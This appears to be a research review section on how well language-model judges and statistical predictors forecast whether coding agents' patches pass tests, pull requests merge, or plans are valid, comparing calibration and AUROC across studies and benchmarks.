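The method estimates an agent's ability from its language model and the software around it, and a task's difficulty from the task's materials. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The method gives useful predictions for tasks it has not seen.

In the SWE-Bench Pro experiment, each judge ranked patches for 100 different tasks, so a judge could get a good AUROC just by recognising the easy tasks. That would not be enough to choose among several attempts at one task, which remained harder even for the agent that Hathidara trained on outcomes. A forecast made before the work can't help with this choice, because it is the same for every attempt.

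However, the evidence that earlier forecasts rank better is weak. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals also overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Gemini had only 22 successes, so moving one successful patch from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.045, more than twice the difference between its two scores. The difference had the same sign for all three models, but this adds only a little evidence, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks and even three independent differences would have the same sign a quarter of the time by chance.

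### Falling confidence during a run

Forecasts made during the work fell as the agent progressed. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the mean forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Since 27% of Claude's patches passed, its mean forecast went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low.

Confidence fell in runs that went on to succeed as well as in runs that failed, so the drop was of little use as a warning. The mean forecasts for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other. At the last checkpoint, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude, both close to guessing. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64.

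Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the size of the drop in confidence was related to the outcome. They found a significant relationship only for Claude (p = 0.04), whose confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would therefore have tended to stop successful ones.

GPT's ECE at the last checkpoint was 0.19, better than any of its scores in the table above, but this was because its forecasts had fallen towards its low pass rate.

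### The bug-hunting prompt

The standard prompt for finished work asks the judge to review the patch and estimate the probability that it is correct. Kaddour and colleagues observed that judges given this prompt listed the patch's good features and seldom tried to show that it was wrong. Their alternative begins by telling the judge that its job is to find problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. It then sets out the work in order:

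1. Explore the code around the change for context.
2. Actively look for flaws in the patch.
3. Report the issues found.

The judge estimates the chance of success only after searching for bugs. The extra searching roughly doubles the cost, from an average of $0.23 and 12.7 steps for a standard review to $0.52 and 23.4 steps for a bug-hunting one.

Searching for bugs improved the forecast for the one-line OpenLibrary patch, which the standard judge gave an 85% chance of passing. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search index. The bug-hunting judge traced the data further, to `get_doc`, the function that builds the output. That function didn't include the new field, so the response would leave it out even if the index returned it. The bug-hunting judge forecast a 25% chance of passing, and the patch failed its tests.

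Over all 100 tasks, the prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failing patches given at least a 70% chance of passing fell from 72% to 45%.

The prompt could produce this improvement in two ways. It might help the judge find real bugs, which would lower its forecasts for bad patches in particular. Or it might lower every forecast, which improves the calibration of any overconfident judge without improving its ranking of patches. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far each patch's forecast fell when they switched prompts, then averaged the drops separately for passing and failing patches.

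| Judge | Mean drop, passing patches | Mean drop, failing patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC, standard → bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the effect was a uniform shift. Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses known outcomes, improved calibration far more, reducing the ECE of GPT's standard forecasts to 0.01. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that ranks patches this poorly can reach it by giving nearly every patch a forecast close to 35%. Still, someone with a record of past outcomes would gain nothing from GPT's bug-hunting reviews.

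Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on failing patches than on passing ones, and their AUROC rose, as expected if the judges were finding real bugs. However, neither difference is statistically significant. Claude's result is more promising, but confirming it would take a larger sample, and Claude's improved AUROC only matched the 0.64 it had achieved before the work.

### Using more than one judge or forecast

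A judge that favours its own model's work could be replaced with a different model. Kaddour and colleagues tried this on a sample of 25, with GPT and Gemini each judging both models' patches. Both judges preferred GPT's patches, which did pass more often in the main experiment. On average, the GPT judge gave GPT's patches a 74% chance of passing and Gemini's 51%, while the Gemini judge gave GPT's 91% and Gemini's 72%. Forecasts were too high in all four pairings, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

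The forecasts were usually wrong even when all three models agreed. Before the agent started work, the models' forecasts were all on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

Combining a judge's forecasts from before and after the work involves a trade-off between calibration and ranking. Taking the lower of the two forecasts improved calibration compared with the standard review, reducing GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst overconfidence, 44 points. The intervals above are wide, so the gain in ranking could be due to chance.

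### Agents that forecast their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their own success, first on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and replied with only a percentage, and attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers warned in the prompt that a failure after a confident forecast would be a very costly mistake. For models with hidden reasoning, they set the reasoning budget to zero, because the model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

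Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no less overconfident than weaker ones. Among Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. Their AUROC also seemed to improve, although most of them still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models.

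A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine contract offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and they kept all earlier results in view. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and roughly broke even. Sonnet became more cautious about acting on its forecasts, but the forecasts fell only slightly and remained too high, and it got no better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to solve them.

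The third experiment resembles the mid-run test on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten models, five each from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call and again after submitting its patch. All ten models were overconfident, even though the researchers had told them that the 
experiment evaluated the accuracy of these estimates and not their success at the tasks.

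In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas the Claude Opus 4.5 judge's confidence fell in 97% of runs in the later study by Kaddour and colleagues. Falling confidence is therefore not a general feature of forecasts made during a run. Differences between the set-ups might explain the opposite results. Barkan and colleagues had the agent assess its own work while doing it, while Kaddour and colleagues had the judge read the record of another agent's run and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. The studies also used different models and benchmarks.

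The Sonnet models ranked their runs better at first, then worse than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but it also slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, which closed the gap. Most of the OpenAI models ranked their runs better as they worked.

For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), the final forecast ranked outcomes significantly better than the forecast made after the first tool call. The other six showed no significant gain. This suggests that seeing the finished work can help some models. It is stronger evidence than the SWE-Bench Pro comparison because it covers five times as many tasks, but it tests only indirectly whether a judge ranks better before seeing the work, since the first forecast came after one step of work and the agent was judging itself.

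### Judges that can read the tests

Forecasting should be easier when the judge can read the tests, because it then only has to predict whether the code does what they check for. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, built such a judge on Claude 3 Opus and tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. They expanded each patch to show every function it changed in full, then gave the judge one test at a time and asked whether the patch would pass it. They counted a patch as a predicted failure if the judge predicted that any test would fail.

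For whole patches, the judge's reported F1 score is 82.1%. F1 combines precision, the share of patches predicted to pass that did pass (72.1%), with recall, the share of passing patches that the judge predicted would pass (95.4%). F1 doesn't count correctly predicted failures, so a judge that predicts a pass for nearly every patch can still score high.

That seems to have happened here. Together with the reported accuracy of 71.4%, these figures imply that about 69% of the patches passed, so a judge that always predicted a pass would have had an F1 of 81.6%. Similarly, about 85% of the individual tests passed, so always predicting a pass would have been about as accurate as the judge, which was right 84.8% of the time. The judge recognised only about one in ten of the tests that failed.

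Yadavally and colleagues also tried versions of the judge that couldn't see the tests. The best F1 was 47.6% with only the task description and the patch, and 49.6% with hints on how to solve the task as well. But the accuracy, precision and recall of those versions imply a pass rate of about 31%, so their scores don't appear to refer to the same outcome as the 82.1%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that seeing the tests helped Claude 3 Opus in this 2025 study, though a current model might make much better use of them.

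### Judges and agents of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of forecasts made before, during and after the work using models from late 2026. The overconfidence figures from February may not apply to those models, because they depend on the agent as well as the judge. By July, the best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. A judge that still gave their patches a 73% chance of passing on average would be about 7 points underconfident, even if it were no better at recognising bad code. Checking how well newer judges rank good patches above bad ones would therefore be more informative than measuring their overconfidence.

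The largest recent test is Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026). Three judges gave verdicts on 8,743 patches that 35 agents wrote for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but could not explore the code. For the median agent, the judges' error rates were as follows:

| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
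| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is the average of the share of good patches accepted and the share of bad patches rejected. It is roughly 0.69 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.62 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5 mini. All three scored higher than the early-2026 judges did with the standard prompt (0.51 to 0.58), even though the three were given less information. But SWE-bench Verified is an older benchmark, and some models have memorised its fixes, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

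Progress is clearer over a longer period. The figures for Claude 3 Opus, given only the task description and the patch, imply that it accepted about 91% of failing patches, which puts its AUROC at about 0.51.

Li found that, on the same tasks, the judges accepted failing patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The pattern held for eight more configurations built on OpenHands, a different agent framework. Faulty tests explain some of the apparent mistakes. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches that failed the tests but that most of the judges accepted, using the maintainers' fix for reference, and agreed with the judges on 23% of them. Correcting for this lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false acceptance rate only from 36.7% to 34.3%, and barely changed the link between false acceptance and agent ability.

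Newer models still overestimate their chances before starting a task, by widely varying amounts. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chances on two sets of command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar pattern in six older models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence was greater in weaker models and in rarer programming languages. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same forecast is a larger overestimate for a model that succeeds less often.

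The best ranking of finished patches comes from methods that go beyond prompting. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.775 to 0.846 for four models on SWE-bench Verified, using a bank of past experience to inform each forecast. For comparison, it also reports AUROCs of 0.595 to 0.806, depending on the model, for a verifier trained on simple features of the patch, such as its size, the number of files it changed and whether it was empty. For at least one model, these features ranked patches better than GPT-6 Sol's verdicts did in Li's test, even though they require no understanding of the code. They are therefore a harder baseline for a new judge to beat than guessing.

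## Forecasting whether a pull request will be merged

Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, lets researchers study merge forecasts separately from forecasts of whether code works. It is written in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer, so the proofs in any change that builds are correct. Reviewers still have to decide whether a new result is general enough, whether it duplicates an old one, and whether its name and documentation follow the project's conventions. About 300 pull requests are waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks.

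*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from this history, with 15,895 snapshots from 12,063 pull requests. Each snapshot is the state of a pull request at a commit that builds. The 11,409 snapshots that Mathlib accepted are labeled merge-ready, and the other 4,486 are labeled not merge-ready. Most of those 4,486 are the first version that built in a pull request that the contributor later revised and Mathlib then accepted. The rest come from pull requests that never merged.

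The judge never sees reviewers' comments. It gets one of three levels of context:

1. The change itself, the files it touches, and short digests of Mathlib's rules on naming, style and documentation.
2. All of that plus automated diagnostics, such as warnings about style or imports.
3. All of that plus the pull request's title and description.

It then answers "merge ready", "not merge ready" or "uncertain", and also gives a probability that the snapshot is ready.

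Four open models judged the whole benchmark from the prompt alone. Two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also search a read-only copy of the repository. They cost more to run, so they judged a sample of 500 merge-ready and 500 other snapshots. The results with the most context were as follows:

| Judge | Ready snapshots called ready | Other snapshots called not ready | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
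|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 0.48 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 0.61 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 0.66 |

The other two open models, Goedel and Kimina, specialise in writing Lean proofs. They failed to produce a valid review for more than 85% of snapshots, so their scores are weak evidence of their judgement.

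Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages before it, so a judge that always answered "merge ready" would get 50%. DeepSeek's 36.0%, the best result from a prompt alone, is lower because "uncertain" answers and invalid outputs count as errors, and DeepSeek gave one or the other on 29% of snapshots. The published figures imply that it called 70% of the merge-ready snapshots ready, but also 67% of the others. It barely distinguished the two groups, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.52.

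Codex nearly always gave a verdict, but it approved too many snapshots. Half of the 1,000 snapshots in its sample were not merge-ready, yet it rejected only 83. Of those rejections, 60 were correct, so a rejection was informative. In the full benchmark, where only 28% of snapshots are not merge-ready, about half of its rejections would be correct at the same error rates.

Claude Code's low score is mostly due to the set-up. It produced no valid output for 44% of snapshots, often because it ran past a five-minute limit. When it did give a firm verdict, it correctly judged 88% of the merge-ready snapshots and 34% of the others, an average of 61%, compared with 54% for Codex by the same calculation. This comparison may overstate Claude Code's accuracy, because it could have timed out on the harder cases.

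More context didn't help either agent. Codex's AUROC was 0.63 with the least context and 0.61 with the most, and Claude Code's fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The probabilities were somewhat more useful than the verdicts. Codex's verdicts, grouped into "ready" and everything else, would give an AUROC of about 0.55, so its probabilities are a better way to sort a review queue. Codex ran with reasoning turned off, so these results may understate what GPT-5.4 can do.

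Xie and colleagues also tested whether judges could recognise progress within a single pull request. They paired 3,687 early versions with the versions that Mathlib later accepted. Counting ties as half, DeepSeek gave the accepted version the higher probability in 51% of pairs and Qwen in 49%, about what chance would give. The agents' sample contained too few pairs for the same test.

These labels record whether a snapshot was ready to merge, not whether its pull request eventually merged. About 82% of the snapshots labeled not merge-ready belong to pull requests that Mathlib later accepted. Some of those contributors may have fixed a serious problem, while others may have only renamed one lemma. A judge that approved the early version might therefore have been almost right, and would have been right if asked whether the pull request would eventually merge.

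A judge can correctly predict that a pull request isn't ready to merge without identifying the reviewers' reasons. Xie and colleagues compared the explanations for 12 correct "not merge ready" answers with the reviewers' comments. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third, while Claude Code identified part of it in all three of its cases. The six explanations from DeepSeek and Goedel were unrelated to the reviewers' concerns or unsupported by them.

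### Learning from the fate of agents' code

Mathlib has unusually strict reviewers and written standards. In most projects, a person gives the agent further instructions as it works, and much of the work never gets a recorded outcome. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a judge on this kind of work, using 38,241 conversations with agents built on OpenHands.

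The conversations were divided into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. Only 6% of the segments belong to a pull request with a known merge outcome. That outcome is also an imprecise label, because every segment of a merged pull request counts as a success, even if the user later deleted all the code that segment produced.

To give each segment its own outcome, Wang and colleagues measured *code survival*:

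survival = (lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines the segment's commits added or modified)

Survival is the fraction of the lines an agent committed in a segment that appear in the merged change, so if 30 of 40 lines appear, survival is 0.75. A line counts as surviving only if its text and file match, so renaming one variable can make useful code look lost. Bad code that nobody noticed also counts as surviving. Only 4% of segments have a label, because the rest have no commit that can be traced to them.

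With so few outcomes, Wang and colleagues added a second source of training data. They had OpenAI's o3 model label every segment on 24 rubric features:

- Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or repeating a failed action.
- Nine describe the user's reply, including its overall sentiment and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo work.
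- Two describe infrastructure failures, and distinguish outside causes from problems the agent created.

The annotator saw the segment and the user's next message, but not the merge or survival outcome. Wang and colleagues then trained a judge based on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the features and the outcome together. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

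| Training data | Merge judge, AUROC on merges | Survival judge, AUROC on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no rubrics | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that survival is the better label to train on. The middle row doesn't support this, because without rubrics the two labels give almost the same result. Adding rubrics lowered the merge judge's AUROC by 0.06 and raised the survival judge's by 0.04, but that gain depended on how they defined the survival label. The survival judge scored 0.69 when only segments that survived in full counted as successes, 0.54 when survival of at least half was enough, and 0.51 when it predicted the surviving fraction directly.

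Each column also scores a judge on its own label, using partly different segments, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.58 could mean that survival is easier to forecast than merging. Scoring both judges on both outcomes would show which label trains the better judge. The small differences are also uncertain. Each AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way if all the test segments were independent, but they come from only 386 conversations, so the true margin is wider.

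The gap between training on benchmarks and training on real outcomes is much larger, at 0.16 for merges and 0.20 for survival. The rubric features suggest a reason. Runs with too little testing were 21 points less likely to succeed on SWE-bench, but only 1 point less likely in real use. Runs where the agent kept repeating a failed action were 20 points less likely to succeed on SWE-bench, but 6 points more likely in real use. A person in the conversation can run the missing tests or get the agent out of its loop, so a judge that has learned to penalise these faults may mark down work that someone will repair.

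In real use, the strongest warning sign was a user's request to remove or undo work, after which success was 13 points less likely. But that request arrives after the segment ends, so a forecast made when the agent finishes can't use it.

### Statistical predictors and leaked outcomes

Simple statistical models can also forecast merges without reading the code. Much of the research on such models uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The November 2025 release has 932,791 pull requests, and a later version has 2.7 million. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 with more detailed records, the same ones that Nachuma and Zibran counted. These come from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars and date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest agents.

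AIDev also draws heavily on a few repositories. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that one repository supplies 8,913 of these pull requests, more than a quarter, and 22 repositories supply half. If researchers split the data at random, the same repositories appear in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by learning patterns specific to a few projects, but do worse on projects that weren't in its training data.

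In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) limited their models to what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens. The features included the length of the title and description, the size of the change, the types of file, the project's popularity and the time of day. Their best model, a random forest, had an F1 of 0.958. They present this as evidence that early forecasts are feasible, but always answering "merged" would score 0.957, because 92% of the pull requests in their data were merged. The model's AUROC was 0.68, so it ranked pull requests better than chance, but not well. With equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

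Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, report a far higher AUROC of 0.96 for agents' pull requests, with a Brier score of 0.073. They aimed to explain merges after the fact, and many of their 64 features, such as the numbers of reviewers and comments, don't exist when a pull request opens. The strongest feature records whether the submitter also closed or merged the pull request. When they did, the odds of a merge were about 5,400 times higher.

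The results for individual agents fit this explanation. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, so the submitter is seldom the person who merges. AUROC was 0.78 for Copilot and 0.81 for Devin. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.997 for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, whose pull requests mostly appear under a developer's own name.

An older result shows how much such features can matter for human work. Pansuriya and colleagues cite a model by Dey and Mockus whose AUROC was 0.94 with every feature and 0.77 without those that change after a pull request opens. Anyone building or checking a merge forecast can apply the same test to each feature:

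| Feature | Available when the pull request opens? |
|---|---|
| Title, description and size of the change | Yes, if taken from the first version |
| The project's merge rate for earlier agent pull requests | Yes, if later decisions are left out |
| Whether the submitter has permission to merge | Yes |
| Whether the submitter did merge it | No |
| Number of reviewers and comments | No |
| Commits made after opening | No |
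| The user's reply to the finished work | No |

Whether the submitter has permission to merge is a legitimate substitute for the feature that leaked the answer. It could be very informative, since Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters themselves merged 78% of accepted agent pull requests. Those pull requests may have had no independent reviewer.

Formatting can also leak the outcome. In MathlibPR, some accepted snapshots lacked their original diagnostics, so Xie and colleagues generated replacements and marked them with a header that appears only in accepted snapshots. The judges they tested show no sign of having used the header, but a judge trained on the benchmark could learn that it means "merged".

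### A language model reading only the description

Siddiq and colleagues compared trained predictors with a prompted language model on security-related pull requests from AIDev. Of the 1,130 that had closed, 61.5% had been merged. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted the outcome from the title and up to 300 words of the description, without access to any code.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of rejections it caught |
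|---|---|---|
| Always "merged" | 0.62 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.60 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 0.54 | 20% |
| Random forest on simple features | 0.61 | 41% |
| fastText, trained on the text | 0.71 | 60% |
| DistilBERT, trained on the text | 0.64 | 85% |

GPT-4o-mini did no better than always answering "merged". Its verdicts without examples imply an AUROC of about 0.52, so it was also close to chance at ranking merged pull requests above unmerged ones. This is weak evidence about language-model judges in general, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and was given only the agent's own account of the work. The result does show that a plausible description is a poor basis for forecasting whether a pull request will be merged.

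The trained text models found more predictive signal, but it may not reflect security or quality. Descriptions often reveal which agent wrote them. In this data, the median description was 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot, and 87% of Codex's security pull requests were merged, compared with 50% of Copilot's. A classifier could learn to recognise an agent by its writing, or a project by its vocabulary, and base its forecast on that agent's or project's merge rate. Testing on projects and agents left out of the training data would show how much of the 0.71 score remains when the classifier can't use merge rates it has already learned.

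### Causes of a merge outside the code

The agent's name alone can be a surprisingly good predictor. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted closed pull requests in 489 popular Python repositories:

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
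| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

On these counts, a forecaster that gave every pull request its agent's merge rate would have an AUROC of 0.76, higher than the 0.68 from the submission-time model of Pansuriya and colleagues. Its Brier score would be 0.14, about 21% better than using the overall merge rate for every pull request. A judge with an AUROC of 0.70 across a mixture of agents may therefore be detecting only which agent wrote the code. Comparing its forecasts for pull requests from the same agent would show whether it is detecting anything else.

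These differences reflect more than the agents' skill. Peralta and colleagues found that 45% of Devin's rejected pull requests in their sample were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 24% because the agent had clearly failed. For Codex, 17% were closed for workflow reasons and 48% because of a clear failure. The differences also depend on how people use each agent. A developer who runs Codex can discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request, but when an agent opens its own pull requests, its rejected attempts are public.

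An agent's merge rate in one set of projects is also an unreliable guide to its rate in another. Devin's pull requests were merged 38% of the time in the Python repositories but 54% of the time in Peralta and colleagues' data. Overall merge rates also change with the mix of agents. Among the security pull requests, the rate rose from 42% in the first quarter of 2025, when nearly all of them came from Devin, to 66% in the second, when many came from Copilot and Codex. A forecaster should use recent figures from the same project where it can.

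Project policy and trust strongly affect whether a pull request is merged, even within a single kind of task. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Acceptance rose from 33% in repositories that had merged few of their other agent pull requests to 84% in those that had merged many. It was 70% where the agent had a good record in the same repository, compared with 31% to 37% otherwise. Merged and rejected fixes didn't differ detectably in the kind of inefficiency they addressed, their descriptions, or whether they included tests or measurements. The shape of the change differed slightly, with deletions making up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones.

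One example comes from the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin proposed a fix to a slow function and reported that it cut the running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, but one maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new performance test, another approved the change, and the pull request was merged 1.1 hours after it was opened.

When Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes that they could run, 6 delivered the promised improvement. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the merged fixes all included changes to tests and the rejected ones all reported measurements. Still, a judge that considered only whether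 each fix worked, and got that right, would often have disagreed with the maintainers.

### The best attainable merge forecast

Peralta and colleagues collected pull requests, of which 6,179 were merged and 3,620 were not. These data allow a rough estimate of how well a judge could forecast merges from code alone. A hypothetical judge might recognise every rejection caused by faulty code but be unable to foresee the others. It would give the faulty patches a forecast of 0 and all the rest the same higher forecast.

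If faulty code caused 36% of the rejections, the share with a clear failure by the agent, this judge ranks 36% of the rejections below every merge and ties on the remaining 64%. Its AUROC is

0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68.

If a judge detected every faulty patch but had no other information, its best forecast for a patch without faults would be a 73% chance of merging, and its Brier score would be only 26% better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. If faulty code also caused every rejection that had no visible reason, it would account for 69% of rejections, the judge's AUROC would be 0.84, and the improvement in Brier score would be 58%.

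The real limit could be lower or higher. The calculation assumes that faulty code never merges, which the performance fixes contradict. It also leaves out the inconsistency between reviewers that METR found. On the other hand, a patch may contain hints about whether it will be merged, such as a title that marks it as an experiment, and a judge can do better if it also knows the project's history.

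An AUROC of 0.70 on merge decisions could therefore be close to the limit for a judge that sees only code, while the same score on hidden tests would leave a lot of room for improvement. On MathlibPR, however, leaving out the pull requests that never merged changed the AUROCs by less than 0.01. This means abandoned work and other workflow closures can't explain the judges' poor results there, although arbitrary revisions might explain some of them.

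A judge forecasting whether a pull request will be merged should have the project's past decisions, the agent's record in that project and any competing pull requests. MathlibPR instructed judges in its prompt to ignore who the author and reviewers were, which suits an assessment of the code but excludes some of the best evidence about a merge. That evidence can mislead a judge meant to find bad code, because it raises the forecast for a faulty patch from a trusted agent in a project that merges almost everything.

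## Forecasting whether a plan will work when carried out

Most of the judges discussed so far assessed finished code. A judge can also assess a plan, the list of actions an agent intends to take, before the agent carries it out. The judge might decide whether the plan is valid, meaning that it would reach the goal if every action had exactly the effect given by the known rules. Or it might forecast whether the plan will succeed when actions don't always have their expected effects, for example because a robot's gripper can slip or a training run can crash.

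As with hidden tests, a perfect judge could be certain whether a plan is valid. But it may still have to give a probability that the plan will work when carried out, such as a 70% chance that a robot will grasp a cup.

### Checking a plan against known rules

Researchers often use Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time, to test whether plans are valid. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. By the standard definition, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also uses, a plan is valid only if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state satisfies the goal.

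An example comes from Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Blocks 5, 2, 1 and 4 form a tower, with 5 at the top, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. A language model proposed these eight actions:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift 5 off 2 | 5 is on 2, nothing is on 5, hand is empty | Yes |
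| 2 | Put 5 on the table | Hand holds 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Lift 2 off 1 | 2 is on 1, nothing is on 2, hand is empty | Yes |
| 4 | Stack 2 on 5 | Hand holds 2, nothing is on 5 | Yes |
| 5 | Pick 3 up from the table | 3 is on the table, nothing is on 3, hand is empty | Yes |
| 6 | Stack 3 on 2 | Hand holds 3, nothing is on 2 | Yes |
| 7 | Pick 1 up from the table | 1 is on the table, nothing is on 1, hand is empty | No: 1 is on 4 |
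| 8 | Stack 1 on 4 | Hand holds 1, nothing is on 4 | Not reached |

After step 6, every block is already where the goal requires. The plan is still invalid, because step 7 is impossible.

VAL, a standard program for checking plans, goes through a plan and updates a list of true facts after each action. Its verdicts are certain, so researchers don't need a language-model judge for problems it can check. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), for example, runs VAL on the models' plans and discards the invalid ones. These problems are still useful for research because the right answers are known, so researchers can test whether a judge can follow a plan's consequences.

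### Early self-critique with GPT-4

In self-critique, the same model writes a plan, judges it, and tries again if it finds a fault. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, let GPT-4 do this for up to 15 rounds on each of 100 Blocksworld problems, then checked its final plans with the plan validator VAL. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. The second figure overstates how often GPT-4 accepts invalid plans, because the loop stops as soon as it accepts a plan, so most of the final plans are ones it accepted.

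*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 more broadly, adding the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. It also used Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "feast" for lifting one block off another. The table shows the share of problems solved and, from a separate test, how often GPT-4 misjudged a solution.

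| Problem | First answer | Self-critique | Feedback from a checker | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-critique made results worse on three of the four problems but improved them on Blocksworld. The biggest losses came from rejecting correct solutions. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of them and then produced worse ones.

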